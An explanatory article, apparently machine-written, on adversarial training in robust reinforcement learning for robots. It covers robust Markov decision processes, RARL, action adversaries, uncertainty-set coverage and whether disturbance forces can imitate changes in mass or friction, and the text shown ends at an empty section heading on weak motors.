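# Disturbance adversaries and real model uncertainty in robust reinforcement learning

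## What is a disturbance adversary, and what is it meant to protect against?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Most of this training for robots happens in a simulator, where falls do no damage. No simulator matches a real machine exactly, and engineers call this mismatch the reality gap. Because of it, a controller that walks well in simulation may fall over when the real floor is slippery or the robot carries a load.

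A disturbance adversary is a second learner that shares the simulator with a robot's controller and earns reward whenever the controller loses it. Depending on the design, it may push the robot, alter its motor commands or falsify its sensor readings, up to some limit on size. The controller has to learn the task despite these disturbances. Designers hope that a controller trained this way will also cope with conditions that were never simulated, such as a load or a slippery floor.

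### States, actions and return

We use the hopper, a standard simulated test robot, as an example. It is a single leg that moves in a vertical plane, with four rigid links (torso, upper leg, lower leg and foot) and three motorised joints. Its state $s$ is a list of 11 numbers, including the joint angles and joint velocities. An action $a$ is three numbers, one command for each motor. The reward $r$ is mostly for moving forward without falling.

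The transition model $P(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. All the physics sits in there: mass, friction, gravity, the strength of the motors. A policy $\pi$ is the rule that turns states into actions, in practice usually a neural network. The return is the reward that a policy can expect to collect over time:

$$R(\pi, P) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

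Here $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The return depends on both $P$ and $\pi$, so the same policy can work well in one simulator and fail in another. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises $R$ for one fixed $P$, the nominal model, which is the simulator with its default parameters and no disturbance. Below, "agent" means the controller in training, which some papers call the protagonist.

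### Worst cases and opponents

Suppose the engineer does not know $P$ but can name a set $\mathcal{P}$ of transition models that contains the true one. A robust Markov decision process asks for the policy whose worst result over that set is as good as possible:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; R(\pi, P)$$

The inner minimum is the worst-case return of $\pi$. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, had a statistical motive for this formula. People estimate transition probabilities from historical data, and the estimates contain errors, so the best policy for the estimated model can do badly under the true one. He read the formula as a contest in which the decision maker chooses a policy, then an opponent, often called Nature in the literature, sees it and picks the most damaging model in the set.

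In a small example from *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0, and the agent then returns to the start. The agent does not know which action is which. If it always takes the same action, its worst-case return is zero. If it tosses a fair coin each time, it secures half of the best possible return, and no policy that looks only at the current state can guarantee more. A policy with memory can, because one round reveals which action is good.

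The two-player zero-sum game puts the opponent inside the simulation. At every step the agent chooses an action $a_t$ and the adversary chooses a disturbance $w_t$ from an allowed set $W$. Both choices affect what happens next:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{\mu} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r(s_t, a_t, w_t)\right], \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t, w_t), \quad w_t \in W$$

The adversary's policy is $\mu$, and its reward is the agent's with the sign reversed. The limit on the size of $w$ is the adversary's budget. Shapley introduced games of this type in 1953, and machine learning papers usually call them Markov games. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) notes that such a game has at least one equilibrium if it has finitely many states and actions. An equilibrium is a pair of policies where neither player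 can gain by changing only its own policy. This result doesn't cover robots with continuous states and actions, so in practice people train both players and hope to end up near an equilibrium.

The two formulas look alike, and papers often switch between them without comment. But the robust Markov decision process starts from a set $\mathcal{P}$ of models that the engineer wants to guard against, while the game has no $\mathcal{P}$ and starts from the moves that the engineer lets the adversary make.

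### Where the adversary enters the loop

According to the thesis *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), variants of the game differ mainly in what the adversary controls. Four kinds matter here.

A force adversary applies an extra force to some part of the robot while the simulator computes the next state, for example a sideways push on the hopper's foot. The agent's readings are still accurate, and its commands reach the motors unchanged.

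An action adversary sits between the agent and the motors. The agent chooses $a$, but the robot executes a different command, such as $a + w$ or, occasionally, one chosen entirely by the adversary. The adversary can affect the hopper only through the hopper's three motors. *Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) points out that this bounds its influence by construction, and argues that it suits uncertainty about actions better than lasting disturbances to the dynamics.

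An observation adversary falsifies the sensor readings. The robot is in state $s$, but the agent receives $\tilde{s}$ and acts on that. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, use the usual budget, under which no component of $\tilde{s}$ may differ from the true one by more than a fixed $\epsilon$. In their example, a traveller can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a long, wide one. The short bridge is better in clear weather, but the wide one may be better in fog. False readings don't change the robot's body or the floor, so they do harm only by changing the agent's decisions.

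A parameter adversary sets physical constants such as mass or friction within a permitted range. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method* (Tanabe, Sato and colleagues, 2022) is the main example, and Nakanishi and colleagues class this method among those in which the constants vary from one episode to the next. Of the four kinds of adversary, this one is closest to the robust Markov decision process as written above, because each setting of the constants defines a transition model.

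*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) divides the disturbances in this list into two kinds. Forces, altered commands and altered constants change the transition model that the agent in effect faces, while false readings change only the link between the state and what the agent perceives. The list leaves out delays in sensing or acting and changes in the appearance of a scene, which *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library for comparing robust methods, treats as separate sources of trouble.

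The main alternative does without an opponent. In domain randomization the engineer draws the simulator's parameters at random, typically afresh for each training episode, so that the hopper practises with a light torso in one episode and a heavy one in the next. The agent maximises its average return over the draws:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \rho}\left[ R(\pi, P_\theta) \right]$$

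Here $\theta$ is the parameters and $\rho$ is the distribution from which the engineer draws them. A policy that fails in one simulator out of twenty may still have a high average score. The engineer must also decide in advance which parameters to vary and how widely, and Lee and Lee note that the method's success depends on those ranges.

### The hypothesis behind robust adversarial reinforcement learning

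Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) wanted to avoid this need to list parameters in advance. Their method, presented in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL), became the reference point for nearly everything that followed. They imagined a walking robot that trains on carpet and then has to cross ice. Its mass and any number of other things might differ too, and they thought it infeasible to list them all. Instead, they observed that "modeling errors can be viewed as extra forces/disturbances in the system". High friction, for example, might appear as extra forces at the points of contact, opposing the motion. They hypothesised that a policy robust to all disturbances would be robust to changed conditions, and so would generalise.

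The observation itself is easy to justify. Let the simulator predict the next state $f(s,a)$ and let the real robot arrive at $f^{*}(s,a)$. Then

$$f^{*}(s,a) = f(s,a) + w, \qquad w = f^{*}(s,a) - f(s,a)$$

This only relabels the error, and it holds for any error. The word "all" is the only substantive part of the hypothesis. Pinto and colleagues knew that no one can sample every disturbance, so they proposed a learned adversary that would seek out the harmful ones. Training then aims for an agent robust to the disturbances this adversary can create, which is a weaker goal than robustness to all disturbances.

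The idea comes from H-infinity control, a branch of robust control theory that designs controllers to keep errors small relative to the size of the disturbance, whatever form the disturbance takes. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Morimoto and Doya, 2005) applied it to learning as a game between an "actor" that controls the system and a "disturber" that tries to upset it. The disturber has no fixed limit, but the agent receives a bonus proportional to the squared size of the disturbance, so a large push helps the disturber only if it lowers the agent's reward by more than the bonus raises it.

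In an earlier conference version, Morimoto and Doya described modelling error as a disturbance and warned that it can be strongly correlated, so the usual treatment of it as random noise may fail. The correlation arises because $w$ in the equation above depends on the state and the action. If a robot is heavier than in the model, for example, the error is present at every step.

The robust controller and a standard one both learned to swing a pendulum upright with a weight of 1 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.01. When the weight rose to 3 kg and the friction coefficient to 0.3, the robust controller still succeeded and the standard one did not. The standard controller needed fewer swings on the original pendulum. The result is encouraging but limited evidence, because it comes from a single altered pendulum with both constants changed at once.

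### How the training works

RARL replaced the simple function approximators of that work with deep neural networks, and the bonus with a fixed limit on force. Both policies start from random parameters, and training alternates between them. First, the adversary's policy stays frozen while the simulator runs a batch of trajectories with both players acting, and an optimiser improves the agent using the agent's own actions and rewards. After a set number of these updates, the agent stays frozen while the adversary learns from new trajectories to lower the agent's reward. Pinto and colleagues ran this for 100 iterations on their easiest task and 500 on the others, using a standard algorithm, trust region policy optimization, for both players. Later work keeps this scheme with small changes. For instance, *UACER* (2025) updates the adversary before the agent in each round.

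The adversary has to keep learning because an agent can overfit to a fixed one. The limit on the adversary's force also has to be chosen carefully. With a limit of zero, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning. As the limit rises, the agent trains on worse trajectories, and past some point learning becomes unstable or the task becomes impossible.

Pinto and colleagues chose by hand where the adversary could push:

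| Task | Robot | Numbers in the state | Where the adversary pushes | Numbers it chooses per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | pole on a cart | 4 | centre of the pendulum | 2 |
| HalfCheetah | two-legged planar runner | 17 | torso and both feet | 6 |
| Swimmer | three links in a viscous fluid | 8 | centre of the swimmer | 3 |
| Hopper | one-legged planar jumper | 11 | foot | 2 |
| Walker2D | two-legged planar walker | 17 | both feet | 4 |

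The adversaries learned sensible strategies. The pendulum's adversary pushed the pole further over when the cart was at rest and the pole was leaning. When the cart was moving fast and the pole was upright, it pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up even more to keep the pole from falling. The hopper's adversary pushed horizontally against the motion while the robot was in the air. Once the foot was on the ground, it pushed to counteract gravity and reduce friction, which makes the foot slip more easily, much as it would on ice.

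Pinto and colleagues wrote that an adversary in a simulator could have "super-powers" beyond applying forces, such as suddenly changing a friction coefficient or a mass. In their experiments, however, all five adversaries only applied forces. The researchers then tested the agents under changed mass and friction, and reported better results than for agents trained without an adversary.

Researchers still use and test the hypothesis. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) applies it to small aircraft, where the policy is expected to generalise to disturbances outside its training. Lee and Lee, who also train against forces and test with changed masses, found that the benefit carried over unevenly across tasks.

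The hopper's adversary pushed on its foot, choosing two numbers of limited size at each step, but the test changed the mass of its torso. A push on the foot may or may not be able to affect the hopper the way a heavier torso does. The same doubt applies whenever an adversary is used to prepare for a feared change, because its disturbances may not be able to reproduce the effects of that change.

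## Which robust problem does a given game actually solve?

Every game against an adversary amounts to a robust Markov decision process for some set of transition models. The simulator and the adversary's allowed moves determine that set, and the agent's guarantee depends on it, but the designer rarely writes it down.

### The induced uncertainty set

Let a rule $\mu$ assign an allowed disturbance $w = \mu(s,a)$ to every state and action. Once the adversary settles on a rule, the agent faces an ordinary transition model:

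$$P_\mu(s' \mid s, a) = P(s' \mid s, a, \mu(s,a))$$

The induced uncertainty set is the collection of all models that arise in this way:

$$\mathcal{P}_W = \{\, P_\mu : \mu(s,a) \in W \text{ for all } s, a \,\}$$

If the adversary may randomise, the set also contains probability mixtures of these models. For a hopper whose foot the adversary pushes, $\mathcal{P}_W$ includes a model where the push is always backwards, another where it is upwards but only when the knee is bent, and one for every other rule that sets the push from the hopper's state. It includes a hopper with a heavier torso only if some rule for pushing the foot reproduces how that hopper moves.

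The game is then the problem $\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_W} R(\pi, P)$. *Beyond discounted returns* (2023), a paper on robust Markov decision processes, makes the same connection starting from the robust problem, by treating the uncertainty set as the adversary's action set.

Sets of this kind are called rectangular because the adversary picks $w$ separately for each state and action, so any choice in one state can go with any choice in another. Physical uncertainty is often not rectangular, because a torso that is 20% too heavy in one state is 20% too heavy in every state. The ranges of physical constants in *RRLS* (2024), a benchmark suite for robust reinforcement learning, are non-rectangular for this reason. A game can still protect against them, but only by also protecting against models in which the torso's mass changes from one state to the next.

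Rectangular sets are still useful because they make the worst model easier to find. Grand-Clément shows that if the set is rectangular and the agent's policy is fixed, finding the worst model is itself an ordinary Markov decision process with the adversary as the decision maker, so standard algorithms solve it. For general sets, even this part of the problem can be NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it.

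### Two games with altered actions

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) defines two action adversaries whose induced sets are easy to write out. In both, the agent chooses an action $a$, the adversary chooses an action $b$ from the same available actions, and a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 determines the adversary's influence.

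In the probabilistic game, the robot executes $a$ with probability $1-\alpha$ and $b$ with probability $\alpha$:

$$P_\alpha(\cdot \mid s, a, b) = (1-\alpha)\,P(\cdot \mid s, a) + \alpha\, P(\cdot \mid s, b)$$

In the noisy game, the robot always executes a blend of the two:

$$P_\alpha(\cdot \mid s, a, b) = P\big(\cdot \mid s, (1-\alpha)a + \alpha b\big)$$

The rewards follow the same pattern. They are the weighted average of $r(s,a)$ and $r(s,b)$ in the probabilistic game, and the reward for the blended action in the noisy one. Letting $b$ range over all allowed actions gives the induced sets:

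$$\mathcal{P}^{\text{prob}}_\alpha = \{(1-\alpha)P + \alpha P^{\bar\pi} : \bar\pi \text{ any policy}\}$$

$$\mathcal{P}^{\text{noisy}}_\alpha = \{P(\cdot \mid s, (1-\alpha)a + \alpha\, b(s,a)) : b(s,a) \in \mathcal{A}\}$$

Here $P^{\bar\pi}$ is the nominal model with the adversary's policy $\bar\pi$ choosing the action, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. Suppose motor commands run from −1 to 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. In the noisy game, a command of 1 can become anything from 0.8 to 1, and a command of 0 can become anything from −0.1 to 0.1. In both games, the undisturbed robot could have brought about whatever happens by choosing some other action in the same state, perhaps at random.

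Tessler and colleagues consider it a major advantage that the designer supplies only $\alpha$ and no uncertainty set, but they acknowledge the tradeoff that the method can't handle every worst-case perturbation. They link the probabilistic game to sudden pushes and the noisy game to errors in mass, based on intuition rather than a derivation from the induced sets.

The probabilistic game has a further property that is easy to miss. Let $v(s)$ be the value of the game from state $s$. One step of the game then splits into two separate problems:

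$$v(s) = (1-\alpha)\max_a \big[r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,v(s')\big] + \alpha \min_b \big[r(s,b) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,v(s')\big]$$

The agent's half doesn't contain $b$, so at each step the agent takes the action that looks best under $v$, as though the adversary weren't going to interfere. The adversary influences it only through $v$, which is lower in states where a wrong action does a lot of damage. So the agent learns to keep away from a cliff edge, where one replaced step is fatal, but it doesn't learn to account for the possibility that its own action, when executed, will have a different effect from the one the simulator predicts.

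### Coverage

Let $\mathcal{P}^{*}$ be the true uncertainty set, the models the agent might really meet in use. Coverage holds if the adversary can reproduce all of them: for every $P^{*}$ in $\mathcal{P}^{*}$, every state $s$ and every action $a$, some $w$ in $W$ gives

$$P(\cdot \mid s, a, w) = P^{*}(\cdot \mid s, a)$$

In other words, $\mathcal{P}^{*}$ lies inside $\mathcal{P}_W$. If the rewards also agree, every policy $\pi$ then satisfies

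$$R(\pi, P^{*}) \;\ge\; \min_{\mu} R(\pi, P_\mu) \quad \text{for every } P^{*} \in \mathcal{P}^{*}$$

To prove this for any true model $P^{*}$, we can pick a disturbance for each state and action that reproduces $P^{*}$ there. These picks form a rule $\mu^{*}$ that the adversary is allowed to use, and $P_{\mu^{*}} = P^{*}$. The policy therefore earns the same return in reality as it would against $\mu^{*}$, and that return is at least the minimum over all allowed rules.

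The bound holds however the policy was trained, so the players needn't have reached an equilibrium. But its right-hand side is a true minimum over adversaries, while the score at the end of training is only the return against one adversary, possibly a poor one. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a small game in which play alternates between two states. One pair of policies earns the first player 6.71, although no policy can guarantee more than 4.74 in this game. Working through the same payoffs shows that the first player's policy in that pair guarantees only −1.26, which is its return against an opponent that responds as well as it can. Anyone who wants to quote the bound therefore has to freeze the agent and look for its worst opponent. In practice this means training a fresh adversary, though the resulting figure is still too high if that adversary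 is imperfect.

Grand-Clément shows that if an uncertainty set estimated from data contains the true model with probability 95%, the robust policy achieves at least its computed worst-case return with probability at least 95%.

### A bridge that may collapse

A traveller can take a bridge, for a reward of 10, or a detour, for a reward of 6. The designer trains against a probabilistic action adversary with $\alpha = 0.1$. If the traveller chooses the bridge, the worst the adversary can do is send them on the detour one time in ten, so the bridge is worth $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 6 = 9.6$. The detour is worth 6 in the worst case, so the exact solution of the game is to take the bridge.

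The bridge may actually collapse with a probability of up to 0.6, in which case the reward is 0. Its worst-case expected reward is therefore $0.4 \times 10 = 4$, not the lower bound of 9.6 computed from the game, so the detour is the right choice.

| What can go wrong | Bridge at worst | Detour at worst | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary replaces the choice, probability 0.1 | 9.6 | 6 | bridge |
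| Adversary replaces the choice, probability 0.5 | 8 | 6 | bridge |
| Bridge collapses, probability up to 0.6 | 4 | 6 | detour |
| Bridge collapses, probability up to 0.9 | 1 | 6 | detour |

A better solver would not help, because the game's solution is already exact. A stronger adversary would not help either, because no value of $\alpha$ makes the detour strictly better. The bridge is worth $10 - 4\alpha$ in the game, which is more than the detour's 6 for every $\alpha$ below 1, and at $\alpha = 1$ the traveller's choice makes no difference. The adversary can only swap one choice for the other, and neither choice ever leads to a collapsed bridge in the simulator. The designer has to let the adversary control the probability of collapse instead.

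The adversary can also have too much power. Suppose it may set the collapse probability as high as 0.9, but the real probability never exceeds 0.2. Coverage holds and the guarantee is valid, but the traveller takes the detour and gets 6, when crossing the bridge would have given at least 8 on average.

Besides lowering performance somewhat, an oversized set can make every policy equally bad in the worst case. In Grand-Clément's example with two unlabelled actions, one good and one worthless, tossing a coin secured half of the best return. If an adversary instead chooses the outcome after seeing the action, the induced set includes models in which both actions are worthless. Every policy then has a worst-case return of zero, so the game no longer gives any reason to prefer the coin toss. Tessler and colleagues may have seen a similar effect on InvertedPendulum, where their probabilistic agent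 did worse than an ordinary one. One of the two explanations they suggest is that the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn the task.

### Conditions on the guarantee

The proof let $w$ depend on the agent's action $a$. In the game of Pinto and colleagues, both players see the state and move at the same time, so the adversary's rule is $\mu(s)$ rather than $\mu(s,a)$. This makes no difference if the agent's final policy is deterministic, because the action is then a function of the state, and an adversary that has learned the policy can in effect infer $a$ from $s$.

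The guarantee can fail when the policy is randomised, as an example adapted from Tessler and colleagues shows. There is one state, commands run from −1 to 1, and the reward is the square of the executed command. The agent and adversary play the noisy game with $\alpha = 0.1$, and the agent tosses a coin to choose between −1 and 1. If the adversary can't see the coin, its best option is $b = 0$, which leaves the agent with $0.9^2 = 0.81$. But if the real motor delivers only 80% of each command, the real return is $0.8^2 = 0.64$, below the supposed worst case. The disturbance $b = -a$ reproduces the weak motor and is just within the budget, but the adversary needs to know $a$ to apply it. Garrido-Merchán points out that in a learned setup, this depends on whether the adversary's network receives the agent's action as an input. In the probabilistic game, seeing the action doesn't help the adversary,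 because its best $b$ is the same whatever the agent does.

The rewards must also match, which they do automatically if the reward depends only on the state, the agent's command and the next state. In the action games, the reward depends on the executed command, so a disturbance could reproduce a real robot's motion but result in the wrong energy penalty. Morimoto and Doya's game also adds a bonus to the agent's reward for each disturbance, which the real system does not. The guaranteed return is therefore the game's value minus the bonus that the matching disturbances would have earned.

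The proof assumes coverage in more states than necessary. A state that the policy never reaches can't affect its return, so coverage matters only along the path the policy follows under the true model. Training episodes for the hopper normally end when it falls, so no disturbance has to reproduce how a heavy hopper lies on the ground. But a slippery floor may take the robot into states that it never visited in training, and coverage has to hold there too.

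Even along that path, coverage is sufficient but not necessary. Let $v(s)$ now be the worst-case value of the policy $\pi$ in the game, starting from state $s$. The guarantee still holds for a true model $P^{*}$ outside the induced set if, at every state,

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P^{*}(s' \mid s,a)\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma v(s')\big] \;\ge\; v(s)$$

This follows from the Bellman inequalities in Grand-Clément's notes. The left side is the value of taking one real step and then continuing the game against the worst-case adversary. If replacing one game step with a real step never lowers the value, replacing two doesn't either, and repeating the argument replaces every step. So the adversary only has to be able to do at least as much harm as the real world at each step, as measured by $v$, and doesn't have to imitate it exactly. A steady tailwind that no allowed push can reproduce may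 well pass this test. However, the test depends on $v$, which is a learned estimate in most applications.

### How control engineers size the set

Control theory has its own version of coverage, called conformance. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) starts from a nominal model and measured trajectories of the real system, then uses a linear program to find disturbance sets that are large enough for the model to account for the measurements but otherwise as small as possible. The method addresses both failures in the bridge example.

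Researchers use three grades of conformance between a model and the real system. The strictest, simulation conformance, requires the model to reproduce every real sequence of states and outputs, and is close to coverage as defined above. Trace conformance requires this only for the outputs, which are the measured quantities. Reachset conformance requires only that the real output at each time step be one the model could have produced at that step. According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), this weakest grade is necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties, such as a robot arm never entering a forbidden region. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) uses it because the stricter grades are harder to achieve for robots with arbitrary disturbances and sensor noise.

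Passing the reachset test isn't enough for a guarantee about return, however. Extending a pendulum example from Lützow and colleagues shows why. In the model, a single kick moves a resting pendulum to angle $+c$ or $-c$, where it remains at the next step. Suppose the reward is one point for being at $-c$ at the first step and one for being at $+c$ at the second. The model always earns exactly one point. A real pendulum that went from $+c$ to $-c$ would earn nothing, yet it would pass the reachset test because both angles are possible at both steps. Return adds up over a trajectory, so the model must also capture how the state at one step depends on the state before it. Lützow and colleagues note that stricter conformance relations generally make the model more conservative.

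A finite set of measurements can confirm that a model conforms to the recorded trajectories, but can't prove that it conforms to all others. Lützow and colleagues bound the probability that a new trajectory falls outside the identified model. The bound holds for any distribution of trajectories, provided the new one comes from the same distribution as the data. If engineers have measured a robot only on dry floors, the bound doesn't apply to its behavior on wet ones.

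The size of the set can vary with the state and the control input. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) measured the gap between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator, and expressed it as a disturbance whose bound depends on both. In tests on a small wheeled robot and a pendulum, a controller designed for the simple model with that disturbance met its specification in the simulator with high confidence. Adversarial training usually gives the adversary one limit for all states, although Tessler and colleagues mention that $\alpha$ could vary with the state. A single limit large enough for the moment when the hopper's foot hits the ground, where simulators tend to be least accurate, is probably far too large for when the hopper is in the air.

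## Can a push imitate a change in mass, friction or motor strength?

An adversary can imitate an error in the simulator's physics only if the equivalent force is within its budget and acts where it can push. For simple physics, we can calculate this force exactly and check both conditions.

### A cart with the wrong mass

A cart of mass $m$ stands on a level, frictionless track. The agent pushes it with a force $u$, the adversary adds a force $w$, and the simulator computes the acceleration $\ddot{x}$ from

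$$m\,\ddot{x} = u + w$$

The real cart has mass $m(1+d)$, so $d = 1$ means twice the mass and $d = -0.5$ means half. Only the agent pushes the real cart, which accelerates at $u / (m(1+d))$. The simulated cart does the same if

$$u + w = \frac{u}{1+d}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad w = -\frac{d}{1+d}\,u$$

The disturbance is therefore proportional to the agent's push:

| Agent's push (N) | Disturbance that imitates double the mass (N) | Disturbance that imitates half the mass (N) |
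|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | +2 |
| 5 | −2.5 | +5 |
| 10 | −5 | +10 |

An adversary limited to 2.5 N can imitate the doubled mass only while the agent pushes with 5 N or less, and the halved mass only while the agent pushes with 2.5 N or less. When the agent pushes with 10 N, the adversary can imitate carts from 20% lighter to 33% heavier. Lighter carts are generally harder to imitate, because the force needed grows without limit as the real mass approaches zero, while imitating a heavier cart never takes more force than cancelling the agent's push.

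The adversary can also push the cart with 2.5 N when the agent isn't pushing. A change in mass can't imitate this, because without a push a cart of any mass stays at rest or coasts at a steady speed. So neither set of models contains the other. Raising the budget to 5 N would cover the doubled mass for every agent push up to 10 N, but it would also let the adversary push an idle cart half as hard as the agent ever pushes. A budget that grew with the agent's push could cover the doubled mass while allowing fewer disturbances that no change in mass can produce.

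The same formula appears in the control of quadrotors, which are drones with four rotors. In *L1Quad*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) consider a drone whose designers assumed a mass $m$ when the true mass is $m_{\text{real}}$. The mismatch is equivalent to a thrust error of $(m - m_{\text{real}})f / m_{\text{real}}$, where $f$ is the commanded thrust. A drone 50% heavier than its designers assumed therefore behaves as if it produced only two thirds of the commanded thrust. Weight needs no separate term, because gravity accelerates heavy and light drones equally.

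### From the cart to a whole robot

A robot with joints obeys an equation of the same kind, with vectors in place of single numbers. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, start from

$$M(q)\,\ddot{q} + C(q,\dot{q}) + G(q) + \tau_{\text{contact}} = \tau$$

Here $q$ lists the joint angles together with the position and tilt of the body, $M$ is the mass matrix, $C$ collects the centrifugal and Coriolis forces, $G$ is gravity, and $\tau$ is what the motors deliver. Let $\Delta$ mark the difference between the real robot and the simulated one. Moving all the differences to the right-hand side gives the disturbance that would make the simulated robot move like the real one:

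$$w = \Delta\tau_{\text{motor}} - \Delta M\,\ddot{q} - \Delta C - \Delta G - \Delta\tau_{\text{contact}}$$

The published formula gives the motor term the opposite sign, which looks like a mistake. The mass term grows with acceleration, and the centrifugal and Coriolis term with the square of the speed. The gravity term depends only on the robot's pose, so it persists when the robot stands still. The contact term exists only while something touches the ground, and the motor term depends on the command. Since $w$ also affects $\ddot{q}$, one has to solve for both together, as for the cart, and the result is a function of state and command.

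For masses, centres of mass and moments of inertia, the equation has a convenient property. *System Identification and Control of Valkyrie through SVA--Based Regressor Computation* (2016), on a humanoid robot, uses the fact that the forces a motion requires are linear in these parameters. They equal $Y(q,\dot{q},\ddot{q})\,\Theta$, where $\Theta$ is the list of parameters and $Y$ depends only on the motion and the robot's geometry. The equivalent disturbance is then

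$$w = Y(q,\dot{q},\ddot{q})\,(\Theta_{\text{assumed}} - \Theta_{\text{actual}})$$

For a given motion, doubling the error doubles the disturbance needed. This rule doesn't apply to changes in limb lengths, which are part of $Y$. *System Identification For Constrained Robots* (2024) uses the same linear form for robots in contact with their surroundings, and notes that some parameters are linearly dependent or impossible to identify. Different changes to a robot can therefore require identical disturbances, and an adversary that covers one of these changes also covers the others.

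### A heavier torso and a push on the foot

The disturbance $w$ has one component for each of the robot's coordinates. The hopper has six coordinates: horizontal position, height, torso tilt and three joint angles. Pinto and colleagues' adversary chooses only two numbers, the components of a push on the foot.

Fixing a 1 kg weight to the centre of the hopper's 3.53 kg torso has the same effect as applying a force to the torso, 9.8 N downwards when the hopper stands still and more when the torso accelerates upwards. A push on the foot can't reproduce this while the foot is flat on the ground, because the floor absorbs the push, which doesn't affect the knee or hip unless the foot slips, tips or lifts. In the air, a push on the foot would have to equal the force on the torso to move the hopper as a whole by the same amount, but it would twist the body differently because it acts at a different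 point.

This adversary therefore can't reproduce the heavier torso at any budget, so the hopper's better results under changed mass must have come from something other than coverage. One possible explanation is better training, because across 50 training runs the hoppers of Pinto and colleagues also earned more reward on average with the robot unaltered.

Pushing the torso directly solves the problem of location, but the limit on the force remains a problem. The four-legged robot in *Proprioceptive Force Estimation for Quadruped Locomotion and Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) trains under random forces on its body of up to 70 N, about the weight of 7 kg. For TOCABI, a humanoid of about 100 kg, Cha and colleagues capped random disturbances at 80 N on the body and 50 Nm on the joints. For comparison, they also trained policies with domain randomization that varied the mass of the robot's links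 by up to 40%. If every link is 40% heavier, the extra weight is about 390 N, nearly five times the 80 N cap. When they later fitted the real robot with feet that were each 3 kg heavier, the extra weight was about 59 N, which is below the cap.

Another option is to disturb every coordinate at once, as Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020) did in *Crossing the Gap* by adding random forces to all the degrees of freedom of a simulated robot arm. Their method had 7 to 13 ranges to tune, depending on the task, compared with 31 to 67 parameters for domain randomization. The two methods did about equally well on a real arm in reaching, pushing and sliding tasks. The forces were white noise unrelated to the command, so they didn't imitate any particular change of mass. Valassakis and colleagues suggest that the forces helped by widening the range of states the agent met in training.

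The same noise is harder to use on legged robots. Campanaro, Gangapurwala and colleagues (2024) tried it on ANYmal C, a four-legged robot, in *Learning and Deploying Robust Locomotion Policies with Minimal Dynamics Randomization*. When the forces on its body exceeded 5 N, roughly the weight of half a kilogram, the robot learned to bounce along on all four legs at once. This gait withstood pushes but wasted energy and was unsuitable for the real machine, so they disturbed only the joints. But noise that changes at every control step averages out to zero, unlike the weight of a load, so they also tried drawing a random torque for each joint at the start of an episode and keeping it until the end. On simulated stairs with altered body mass, agents trained with these constant torques had a success rate that was on average 53% better than that of agents trained with the changing noise. *HiLo*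 (2025) uses the same constant torques on a humanoid to imitate a payload or an error in joint position.

A constant torque only roughly imitates a load. The torque that a heavy backpack puts on a knee depends on how far the knee is bent, and it is almost zero when the leg is straight.

### A slippery floor

Friction limits how hard a foot can push sideways before it slides. The limit is the friction coefficient multiplied by the normal force, which presses the foot and the floor together. With a normal force of 500 N, a fall in the coefficient from 1.0 to 0.2 reduces the available grip from 500 N to 100 N. To imitate this loss of grip, the adversary has to apply up to 400 N, but only while the foot is on the ground and the step requires more than 100 N of grip.

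A sideways push is an inefficient way to imitate a slippery floor, because the rough floor in the simulator resists the adversary as well. Suppose a step requires 150 N of grip. The slippery floor provides only 100 N, so the foot slides. The rough floor provides 500 N, so the adversary has to add 400 N to exceed the grip by the same 50 N. If it added only 300 N, the foot would not slide.

An upward push imitates the slippery floor better. If the adversary pushes up on the foot with 400 N, only 100 N still presses the foot against the floor. With a friction coefficient of 1.0, the grip is 100 N, exactly as on the slippery floor, and the adversary doesn't need to know how much grip the step demands. The rest of the robot is unaffected as long as the push doesn't tip the foot. The hopper's adversary learned this strategy. A push on the foot can therefore imitate low friction well, even though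 it can't imitate a heavier torso.

The adversary's force limit is again a difficulty, because the required push is 80% of the normal force, which changes throughout every step. An adversary limited to 100 N can reduce the effective coefficient from 1.0 to 0.8 when the normal force is 500 N, and to 0.2 when it is 125 N. When the normal force is below 100 N, the adversary can lift the foot off the ground, which a slippery floor cannot do. The researchers varied friction separately when they trained the four-legged robot with forces of up to 70 N.

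### Weak motors

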